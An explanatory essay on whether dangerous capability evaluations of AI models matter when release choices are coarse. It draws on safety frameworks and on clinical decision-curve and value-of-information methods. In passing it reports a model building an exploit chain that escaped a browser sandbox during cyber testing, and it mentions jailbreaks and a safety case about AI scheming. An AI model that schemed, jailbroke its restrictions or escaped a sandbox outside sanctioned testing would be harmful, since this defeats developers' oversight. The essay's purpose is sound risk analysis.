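# Are dangerous capability evaluations useful only when response options are fine-grained?

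## Dangerous capability evaluations and the decisions they inform

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run these evaluations on their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent groups run them too. Cyberattacks and biological weapons get much of the attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists chemical, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy.

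People run dangerous capability evaluations to help decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. How much a result helps depends partly on what they can do in response. A company that can only release or withhold a model may well make the same choice whether its analysts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand or one in two thousand. With a wider choice of responses, the difference might matter. A much stronger claim is that these evaluations are useful only when the response options are fine-grained.

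### What the tests measure

According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it weakens an existing obstacle between a particular actor and a harmful outcome. Test designers therefore have to specify both the actor and the obstacle. For example, help with writing malware may make a big difference to a lone criminal but changes little for a state's hacking unit.

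OpenAI tested the cyber abilities of its model Astra in the summer of 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that requires a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

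Biological ability is harder to test because part of the difficulty of making a pathogen is laboratory work that a chatbot cannot do for its user. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal lab experience and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with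 a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Another study that CSIS describes found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This is compatible with the laboratory trial's finding, because writing a protocol is a different task from carrying it out. A company that saw only the protocol study would have had more reason to worry than one that saw both. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, which are several generations old by late 2026.

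### From a result to a response

In principle, a company's response to such findings depends on its safety framework, a published policy on how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Many frameworks are built around what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments, in which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop if a model's measured ability reaches a certain level, called a capability threshold. Stelling and colleagues want both the threshold and the required response to be measurable. For example, a certain score on a hacking benchmark might trigger a required level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions),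 and a developer unable to reach that level would pause.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds for cyber ability, High and Critical. At High, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, the highest threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model meets the Critical definition if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its early tests of Astra could not rule out that level, and it stepped up the testing of its safeguards. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the definition. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections, which it now judged sufficient, and it released the model two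 days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Anthropic faced a biological version of this in May 2025. Claude Opus 4 performed so much better on the company's tests that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training develop weapons. As a precaution, it switched on a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates two levels of chemical and biological ability. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background make and use known types of weapons. It reaches the higher level if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon. For the lower level, Anthropic commits to keeping the ASL-3 protections, which include filters on the model's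 conversations and exemptions for trusted users. For the higher level, it extends protections at least as strong to more kinds of use.

These commitments are looser than the if-then form suggests. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%, and they found many commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly predict what the company would do. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to judge how useful an evaluation is, because they can't tell whether a result changed a decision without knowing what the company would otherwise have done.

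### Capability, risk and forecast

A capability is what a model can do under stated test conditions. The risk from the model depends as well on who gets hold of it, what they try, and what stands in their way. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as a product:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the product of these three with the model in the world minus their product without it. This difference is then multiplied by a factor for the release condition, the form in which the developer makes the model available. The factor is 1 for access through a public API (which lets outside programs send requests to the developer's servers), lower for restricted access,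 and can be higher for open weights, which anyone can download and modify.

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, one in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs $2 million, for an expected annual loss of $20 million. A model that doubles the success rate adds another $20 million if it is available through a public API. If limiting access to vetted users multiplies that addition by 0.1, it falls to $2 million, and if releasing open weights multiplies it by 3, it rises to $60 million. The model's benchmark score is the same in all three cases. Anterola and colleagues stress that their own factors are assumptions for illustration, and nobody has good measurements to replace them.

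Risk can also change when capability does not, and at Anthropic a gap in safeguards worsened a risk rating without any new test score. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the company's filters against biological-weapons requests were not running on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After Anthropic disclosed the gap, its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon worsened but did not rise above "low", according to the blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

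A forecast is a probability, stated in advance, that a given harm will happen within a given time if the developer takes a given course. Decision-makers need forecasts to compare courses, but no evaluation provides one directly. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench does not mean that an attack is certain, or even likely. The probability may also be above zero when a score is low, because testers may overlook a route to harm or fail to draw out what the model can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns. Turning a score into a forecast takes a good deal of judgement about attackers and defences. An evaluator speaking in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* recalled trying to define danger as a combination of set levels of hacking, planning and social engineering ability. The combinations became "really a big mess", and the team felt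 it could not defend them.

The frameworks define their thresholds in different terms. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm, so a model can cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that many thresholds don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

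### Coarse and fine-grained responses

A response option is an action that a decision-maker can take after an evaluation. A set of options is coarse if it has only a few options with widely different consequences, such as releasing a model or withholding it. It is fine-grained if it also has options in between, or options aimed at a particular part of the problem. People use "fine-grained" for at least three properties, and a set of options can have one without the others.

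One way response options can be fine-grained is by having more steps in severity. Between open release and complete withholding, a developer might add filters, then monitor use more closely, then limit access to vetted users. Each step is more burdensome but prevents more harm.

Responses can also target particular abilities and people, leaving everyone else's use largely alone. OpenAI released Astra broadly but kept its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as high-risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing frameworks prescribe what developers must do as capability rises but offer little guidance on who may obtain it.

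The last is ease of reversal. A developer can close an API tomorrow. It cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

A measure's precision is separate from its reversibility. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to pause the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is imprecise because it keeps the new models from harmless users as well as dangerous ones, but the company can lift it at any time. Publishing a model's weights after removing its knowledge of virology would be precise but permanent.

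The three properties also require different things from a test. To choose among responses of different severity, a developer needs to know how dangerous the model is. To target a restriction, it needs to know which ability is dangerous and in whose hands, which an overall score does not show. Easy reversal makes it less harmful to act on a mistaken result and gives testers a reason to keep testing after release.

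### The argument and its readings

The case for the claim starts from the idea, already held by people who build evaluations, that a test should be designed around a decision. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise designers to identify first the decision a test will serve, then the threat, then the capability that would make the critical difference to an attacker, and finally the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. Their running example is an official deciding whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure from the inside. The capability that matters is moving undetected between machines inside a network, and the threshold might be code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time. Scoring should also fit the decision. A pass-or-fail mark suits the worry that a model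 could carry out an attack alone, whereas marks for each sub-task suit the worry that it could help a human with the hard parts.

From there the argument takes three steps:

1. An evaluation is useful only if some possible result would change what someone does.
2. With coarse options, few results would change anything.
3. So evaluations are useful only with fine-grained options.

No author is known to have defended the argument in this form. Gekker and colleagues support something close to its first premise but do not draw its conclusion. Their example is a yes-or-no decision about deployment, and they plainly think a test can inform it, since missing a capability could lead to a dangerous system being deployed and an overly strict test could block a useful one.

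It does not follow that dangerous capability evaluations are useful only when response options are fine-grained. An official who will refuse deployment if the attack code works and allow it otherwise has just two options, and uses the test result to choose between them. Defending the strict claim would require showing that no result a real evaluation could produce would ever change a two-way choice. The opening premise is also disputable, since evaluations may have uses outside the release decision.

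A weaker, comparative version of the claim is that evaluations are more useful when response options are finer-grained. This may be false, because adding an option can reduce a test's influence on what the developer does. For example, a new safeguard could be so cheap and effective that the developer would apply it whatever the test found.

On the practical reading, the responses now open to developers and governments are too coarse for today's evaluations to be worth much. This is an empirical claim, and the situation could change within months. The Astra findings came with a delay, new safeguards and restricted access, which looks like a counterexample, but OpenAI had begun to step up its safeguard testing in August, when it knew only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 for a similar reason. In both cases, a wide range of results, from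 "possibly" to "certainly", would have led to much the same preparations, and a sharper test would have changed them only by ruling the danger out. How often a sharper test changes the response depends on where the threshold between two responses falls and how far a result can move a forecast towards it. Clinical researchers face the same problem when a test result has to settle whether to treat a patient, and they measure a test's value at such a threshold by its net benefit.

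## Net benefit and the threshold at which a risk estimate changes a decision

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient can make two mistakes. Treating someone who does not have the disease causes needless side effects and expense, and failing to treat someone who has it loses the benefit of treatment. The threshold probability is the probability of disease at which the doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating, and it depends on how bad each mistake is. A developer deciding whether to withhold an AI model that may be dangerous has the same problem.

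### From costs to a threshold

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the threshold from two quantities. L is the loss from a needless intervention, such as treating a healthy person. P, which here is an amount and not a probability, is the gain from a needed intervention. If the patient has the disease with probability p, treatment brings an expected gain of pP and an expected loss of (1 − p)L. The doctor should treat if the gain is larger:

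pP > (1 − p)L

Moving the terms in p to one side gives

p > L / (L + P)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, pt. It depends only on the ratio of L to P, so the doctor does not have to estimate either one separately.

The calculation can also start from a threshold and work out the values behind it. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, imagine a panel writing guidelines for heart attacks. The panel recommends aggressive treatment for patients whose risk of dying within 30 days is above 2%. It is indifferent at exactly 2%, where a 2% chance of treating someone who needs it balances a 98% chance of treating someone who does not. The panel therefore considers the benefit of one needed treatment equal to the harm of 49 unnecessary ones.

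Doctors may find it easier to think in numbers of procedures. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a urologist who is willing to do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That implies a threshold of 10%, so the urologist considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

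The threshold depends on the intervention as well as the disease. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it a side effect that is just as serious. For someone with a 10% risk, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A patient with a 7% risk should take this more effective drug but not the original one. In the same way, a developer could reasonably filter a model's conversations at a probability of harm too low to justify withholding the model.

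A threshold probability is different from a capability threshold. OpenAI's definition of its Critical level, for example, does not specify how probable severe harm must be for the benefits of withholding the model to outweigh the drawbacks.

A new risk estimate should change a decision only if it crosses the decision-maker's threshold. A revision from one in a thousand to one in two thousand should change a company's decision only if its threshold lies between those two figures. A much larger revision, from 40% to 20%, would not change the decision of a company with a threshold of 10%.

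### How net benefit scores a test

Net benefit extends this reasoning from one patient to a group. Suppose doctors test n people and treat everyone the test flags. TP is the number of true positives, the flagged people who have the disease, and FP is the number of false positives, the flagged people who do not. Then

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × pt/(1 − pt)

The last fraction is the odds at the threshold probability, which equal L/P. It converts needless treatments into the same unit as needed ones, so at the heart-attack panel's threshold of 2%, each false positive counts as 1/49 of a true positive. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to treating seven sick people in every hundred without treating anyone needlessly.

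Vickers and his co-authors apply the formula to an imaginary study of 100 men who are candidates for a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have an aggressive cancer. A new blood marker flags 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1/9, and the two strategies compare as follows:

- Biopsy everyone: 25/100 − 75/100 × 1/9 = 0.167
- Biopsy only the men the marker flags: 22/100 − 50/100 × 1/9 = 0.164

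Using the marker spares 25 men a needless biopsy but misses three cancers. For a doctor who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, missing three cancers is as bad as doing 27 needless biopsies, so using the marker is slightly worse than ignoring it.

A test has to beat two strategies that don't use it, treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero by definition. Treating everyone has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × pt/(1 − pt), where π is the prevalence (the share of the group with the disease) and pt is the threshold. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, point out that this falls to zero when the threshold equals the prevalence. Treating everyone is the better default below that point, and treating no one is better above it. The highest net benefit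 any test can reach is π, which comes from treating every sick person and nobody else.

Hoessly (2026) shows in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that a test beats treating no one if the rate of disease among the people it flags is above the threshold, and beats treating everyone if the rate among the people it does not flag is below the threshold. In the prostate study, three of the 28 men the marker did not flag had cancer, a rate of 10.7%. A doctor with a threshold of 10% should biopsy those men too, so the marker is of no use to that doctor.

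### Why an accurate test may not help

The marker detects 88% of the aggressive cancers. But many common measures of accuracy leave out the consequences of the decision, so a test can do well on them and still improve little or not at all on a default choice.

One such measure is discrimination, the ability to give higher risks to people who have the disease than to people who don't. Researchers often report it as the area under the curve (AUC), or c-statistic, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick person above a randomly chosen healthy one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) used 500 patients from a large clinical trial to test a model that predicts death after a heart attack. Its AUC was 0.847. At the 2% threshold, its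 net benefit was 0.0692, against 0.0672 for treating everyone. That difference is equivalent to either two more true positives or 98 fewer needless treatments per 1,000 patients.

The gain is small because 8.6% of these patients died, far above the 2% risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so treating everyone was already a good strategy. The sample of 500 patients was too small to establish that the model was better, as the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0050 to +0.0055. Value-of-information analysis estimates the benefit of resolving such uncertainty, called the expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

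Poor calibration can also make an accurate ranking useless. A model is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the disease. In their step-by-step guide, Vickers and colleagues consider dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might well decline a biopsy. They cite a real prostate model that did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer. If a model instead estimates everyone's risk at twice its true value and the threshold for treatment is 6%, doctors will treat people whose true risk is between 3% and 6%, and on average the treatment will leave those people worse off.

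Choosing a cutoff is a further difficulty. Rousson and Zumbrunn modelled the risk of death from heart disease using the records of 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it within 30 years. They turned the model into a yes-or-no test by choosing the cutoff that maximised a standard measure of accuracy, the share of sick people correctly flagged plus the share of healthy people correctly cleared. That cutoff was a predicted risk of 30.6%. The test was useful for decision-makers with a threshold near that figure, but as the threshold moved away from it, the test's net benefit quickly dropped below that of treating everyone or no one.

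The same test result can imply different risks in different groups. Kerr and colleagues describe a biological marker that behaves identically in two populations, but 1% of people in the first population have the disease, compared with 10% in the second. The same reading implies a risk of 1.6% in the first and 15.5% in the second. At a treatment threshold of 10%, it would justify treatment only in the second.

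Similarly, a benchmark can reliably rank AI models from least to most dangerous without showing which of them, if any, are safe enough to release.

### Decision curves

People often disagree about the threshold. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed a way to evaluate a test without settling that disagreement first. They plot the test's net benefit against a range of threshold probabilities to get a decision curve, and add lines for treating everyone and treating no one. At any given threshold, the strategy with the highest line is best.

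People who know the decision have to set the range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues describe a urologist who would do a biopsy at a risk of about 10%. The urologist reasons that some other urologists might go as low as 6% or 7%, but that nobody should go below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Some older patients might not agree to a biopsy unless their risk was at least 15%, and hardly anyone would refuse one at a risk above 20%. The reasonable range is therefore 5% to 20%.

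Within that range, the blood marker beats biopsying everyone only at thresholds above about 11%. A statistical model plotted on the same graph is the best strategy at every threshold from 5% to 20%. A clinic could adopt the model without deciding which of its urologists has the right threshold, whereas the marker would help only those more reluctant to biopsy. If everyone agreed on one threshold, a single comparison at that threshold would be enough, without a curve.

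### A release decision with two options

In an invented example, a developer can only release a model or withhold it. Releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and releasing a safe one does none. Withholding any model loses 10 units of benefit, because its users go without it. Withholding a dangerous model therefore has a net gain of 90, since it prevents 100 units of harm but still loses the 10 units of benefit. The threshold probability of danger, above which withholding is the better choice, is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%.

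In 1,000 comparable cases, 100 models are dangerous. An evaluation flags 200 models, of which 60 are dangerous and 140 are safe, and it misses the other 40 dangerous ones. If the developer withholds the flagged models and releases the rest, the net benefit is

60/1,000 − 140/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.044

Withholding everything has a net benefit of 100/1,000 − 900/1,000 × 1/9, which is zero, the same as releasing everything.

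Adding up the costs directly gives the same ranking. Releasing all the models costs 10,000 units, or 100 for each of the 100 dangerous ones. Withholding all of them also costs 10,000. Following the evaluation costs 6,000, made up of 2,000 for the 200 models withheld and 4,000 for the 40 dangerous models released. The evaluation therefore saves an average of four units per model, compared with nine for a perfect evaluation, and is worth running if it costs less than four units per model.

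This evaluation cuts the developer's expected loss by 40% with only the two bluntest options available, even though it misses 40% of the dangerous models and 70% of its alarms are false. This refutes the strict claim that evaluations are useful only when response options are fine-grained.

How far this result extends depends on the threshold. The risk that a model is dangerous is 30% if it is flagged (60 in 200) and 5% if it is not (40 in 800). By Hoessly's rule, the evaluation beats both defaults only if the threshold lies between 5% and 30%. In the table, the loss from withholding a model varies, while the loss from releasing a dangerous one stays at 100. The net benefit of releasing everything is always zero.

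| Cost of withholding | Threshold | Net benefit of withholding all | Net benefit of following the evaluation | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.082 | 0.057 | Withhold all |
| 5 | 5% | 0.053 | 0.053 | Withhold all or follow the evaluation |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 0.044 | Follow the evaluation |
| 20 | 20% | −0.125 | 0.025 | Follow the evaluation |
| 30 | 30% | −0.286 | 0 | Release all or follow the evaluation |
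| 40 | 40% | −0.500 | −0.033 | Release all |

If the loss from withholding is only two units, a 5% risk is too high to accept, so the developer should withhold even the models that pass. If the loss is 40 units, a 30% risk is worth taking, so the developer should release even the models that fail. In both cases the evaluation still separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, but its results don't change what the developer should do.

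The original numbers also make the evaluation especially useful. The share of dangerous models is 10%, exactly the threshold, so without a test the developer has no reason to prefer one default to the other, and information helps most in that situation. Suppose instead that only ten models in 1,000 are dangerous, and that the evaluation still catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags the same proportion of safe ones as before. It would then flag 160 models, of which six are dangerous, a risk of just under 4%. This is below the 10% threshold, so the developer should release the flagged models too, and withholding them would be worse than having no evaluation.

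A more accurate test can make up for some of this. Suppose that 90 of the 200 flagged models in the original 1,000 cases are dangerous instead of 60. The risk is now 45% among flagged models and 1.25% among unflagged ones, so the evaluation is useful at any threshold between them, including the 2% threshold at which the weaker version was useless. A perfect test would be useful at every threshold between zero and 100%. Coarse options are therefore a more serious problem for weak evaluations than for strong ones. Adding a third option, such as release with safeguards, would create new thresholds where a result could matter.

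No developer has a record of 1,000 comparable releases, so both the rates and the costs in a real case would come largely from judgement.

### Common errors

Clinical researchers have used decision curves long enough to document typical mistakes, several of which could mislead someone assessing whether AI evaluations are useful. Capogrosso and Vickers (2019), in *A systematic review of the literature demonstrates some errors*, examined 50 articles that used the method and found that 54% plotted an inappropriate range of thresholds, though 81% clearly reported which clinical decision was at issue.

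*Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) lists failing to name the decision as the first error. A cancer model might inform a decision to do a biopsy, and a model of surgical complications might inform a decision to operate. Without a decision, there are no needless or missed interventions to count, so no one can say what the net benefit measures. The paper makes an exception for general forecasts, such as how long a cancer patient is likely to live, which people use for many kinds of personal choices. Similarly, a claim that an AI evaluation is useful or useless is incomplete unless it specifies the alternatives. An evaluation that cannot change whether a model is released or withheld may still change whether it is offered through a public API or only to vetted users.

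Plotting thresholds that no one would hold makes a test look useful to more people than it is. Nobody would demand an 80% chance of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy, so a prediction model's net benefit at 80% is irrelevant. In the release example, the whole range from 5% to 30% would be irrelevant if the harm were a catastrophe and every reasonable decision-maker would withhold an AI model at a 1% risk. A critic can make the opposite mistake by dismissing an evaluation as useless after testing it only at thresholds that no developer or government holds.

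Some researchers choose the threshold after seeing the decision curve. *Seven Common Errors* describes a cancer model that does well at thresholds from 25% to 50%. It would be a mistake to recommend using the model with a threshold in that range, because typical thresholds for a biopsy are around 10%, where using the model would do more harm than giving everyone a biopsy. Kerr and colleagues explain that the curve cannot show which threshold is right, because the data behind it contain people's predicted risks and whether they had the disease, but not the benefits and costs of treatment. A developer that set its tolerance for risk at whatever level made its evaluations look informative would make the same mistake.

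Comparing the height of the curve at different thresholds is also misleading. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, warn that differences in net benefit are not comparable across thresholds. In the table above, the evaluation has a higher net benefit at 5% than at 10%, but at 5% it is no better than withholding every model. The useful comparison is between the evaluation and the better default at the same threshold.

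A single curve also assumes that an intervention has the same harms and benefits for everyone. Kerr and colleagues construct a case in which two risk models have almost identical curves for a whole population, yet each is clearly better in a different half of it. They recommend a separate curve for each group with its own threshold. For AI, this would mean analyzing a flagship model with millions of users separately from a minor research model, because withholding the flagship would forgo far more benefit.

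Some decision-makers have no threshold. Vickers and colleagues consider a prediction model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 40% when nobody knows whether 40% is high or low. The doctor cannot use the estimate to decide on a biopsy, and it is pointless to ask for the model's net benefit. A developer has the same problem if it cannot say roughly what probability of severe harm would lead it to withhold a model, and more precise evaluations would not solve it.

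## How the value of information from an evaluation is calculated

The evaluation in the release example saves the developer an average of four units per model. This is its value of information, the expected payoff of the best choice after seeing a result minus the expected payoff of the best choice before seeing it. A developer can estimate this value in advance and compare it with the evaluation's cost.

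Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells an example that Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, published in 1931. A photographer has to decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. A forecast is valuable to him if a bad one would keep him at home, but not if he would go regardless.

### When a result is worth nothing

If the best choice is the same after every possible result, the evaluation doesn't change the expected payoff, so the value of information is zero. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) show that this can happen for opposite reasons when companies evaluate AI agents already in use. In their mathematical model, a company runs evaluations to find faults and then repairs them. Evaluation has no value if the company has no capacity for repairs or has fixed its repair schedule in advance.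 It also has no value if the company can repair every fault for free, because it would repair everything anyway. If the company can make only one repair and has two candidate faults, the value of knowing which is worse is the difference between them. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a company cannot judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget.

Outsiders often can't tell whether the result of a dangerous capability evaluation could have changed a decision. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) claiming that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) could not establish whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.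 If no finding in the safety case could have delayed the deployment, it had no value for that decision, however sound its argument was.

### Why free information never lowers the expected payoff

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Hosiasson's 1931 paper contains a closely related argument.

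Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. Someone has to choose an action a without knowing which state of the world s is true, and can first see a result k. The payoff is u(a, s), and P(k|s) is the probability of seeing result k if s is true. The expected payoffs are:

- Choosing before the result: max over a of [ Σk Σs P(s) P(k|s) u(a, s) ]
- Choosing after the result: Σk [ max over a of Σs P(s) P(k|s) u(a, s) ]

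The two formulas differ only in whether the maximum comes before or after the sum over results. In the first, the decision-maker picks one action for all results, while in the second they can pick a different action for each result. Since they could still pick the same action every time, the second payoff can't be lower than the first, and it is higher unless a single action is best whatever the result.

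This applies to expected payoffs, not to every case. In the release example, the evaluation wrongly flags 140 safe models in every 1,000, and a developer that would otherwise have released those models is worse off for having evaluated them. The gain from catching 60 dangerous models outweighs that loss.

The proof also assumes that the decision-maker updates their beliefs correctly and then chooses the best action, and that observing the world does not change it. Skyrms illustrates how the last assumption can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The proof concerns one person deciding alone, and information can do harm when other people react to it.

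### Perfect and imperfect information

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is what a perfectly accurate test would be worth. In the release example, the prior (the probability of danger before any evaluation) is 10%, and the developer expects to lose 10 units whether it releases or withholds the model. With a perfect test, it would withhold only the one model in ten that is dangerous, losing 10 units each time, for an average loss of one unit. The EVPI is the difference between the two expected losses, or nine units.

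The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a particular imperfect test. The evaluation in the example flags one model in five. A flag raises the probability of danger from 10% to 30%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 5%. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these probabilities must average 10%, because a developer that expected an evaluation to raise its estimate should have raised the estimate already. Acting on the result reduces the average loss from 10 units to six, so the EVSI is four. No evaluation in this situation could be worth more than nine.

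Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, write both quantities in terms of net benefit (NB). E is an average over everything the decision-maker is unsure about, and D is the new data:

EVPI = E[max NB] − max E[NB]

EVSI = E[max E(NB | D)] − max E[NB]

The maximum is always over the available strategies. Both formulas subtract the net benefit of the best strategy given what the decision-maker already knows.

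In the release example, releasing everything and withholding everything both have a net benefit of zero, so the EVSI equals the evaluation's net benefit of 0.044. The EVPI is 0.1, since one model in ten is dangerous and a perfect test would catch them all. Withholding a dangerous model gains 90 units, so multiplying by 90 converts the EVSI back to four units and the EVPI back to nine. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) shows that whenever the default is not to intervene, a test's net benefit is its value of information divided by the gain from a needed intervention. When the default is to intervene, the value comes from the test's advantage over intervening every time.

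Both values depend heavily on the prior. In the table, the costs stay the same, and the evaluation still flags 60% of dangerous models and 15.6% of safe ones.

| Prior probability of danger | Best choice without an evaluation | EVPI | EVSI of this evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 10% | Either | 9 | 4 |
| 15% | Withhold | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| 20% | Withhold | 8 | 0 |
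| 50% | Withhold | 5 | 0 |

The EVPI peaks when the prior equals the threshold probability of 10%. Below the threshold, the developer would release the model by default, so perfect information is worth 90 units times the chance that the model is dangerous. Above the threshold, the developer would withhold the model by default, so perfect information is worth 10 units times the chance that the model is safe. The EVPI falls much more steeply as the prior drops below 10% than as it rises above 10%.

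If the prior probability that the model is dangerous is 20%, perfect information would be worth eight units, but this evaluation is worth nothing. Even a model that passes has a 10.6% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should withhold it anyway. The developer has the same two options with perfect information, so the evaluation is useless here because it is too inaccurate to change the decision.

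Having only two options also limits how much any evaluation can be worth. If releasing a dangerous model caused a loss of a million units instead of 100, the EVPI would still be below 10, because the developer could avoid the danger by withholding every model, at a loss of 10 units each. When a catastrophe is possible and withholding loses little, even a perfect evaluation is only slightly better than withholding everything, because its only added benefit is that the developer can release the safe models.

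### When an evaluation is worth its cost

Evaluations cost money and take time, and some medical tests can injure the patient. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for the probability of disease that take this into account. A doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold. Only between the two should the doctor test and base treatment on the result.

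Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considers a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. An untreated clot has a 10% chance of being fatal, and treatment reduces this to 2%. The treatment also kills 1% of people who have no clot. Treatment therefore lowers the risk of death by eight percentage points in a patient with a clot and raises it by one in a patient without, so the treatment threshold is a 1/9 (11.1%) probability of a clot.

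Venography, which Habbema assumes is perfectly accurate, would show whether a patient has a clot, but it kills 0.2% of patients. If the doctor would otherwise not treat, testing saves 8% of the patients who have a clot, which outweighs the 0.2% risk when the probability of a clot is above 2.5%. If the doctor would otherwise treat, testing spares patients without a clot a 1% risk of death. This outweighs the risk of the test when at least 20% of patients have no clot, so the test-treatment threshold is an 80% probability of a clot. Venography is therefore worth doing across most of the range of probabilities, despite its risk, because it is assumed to be perfectly accurate.

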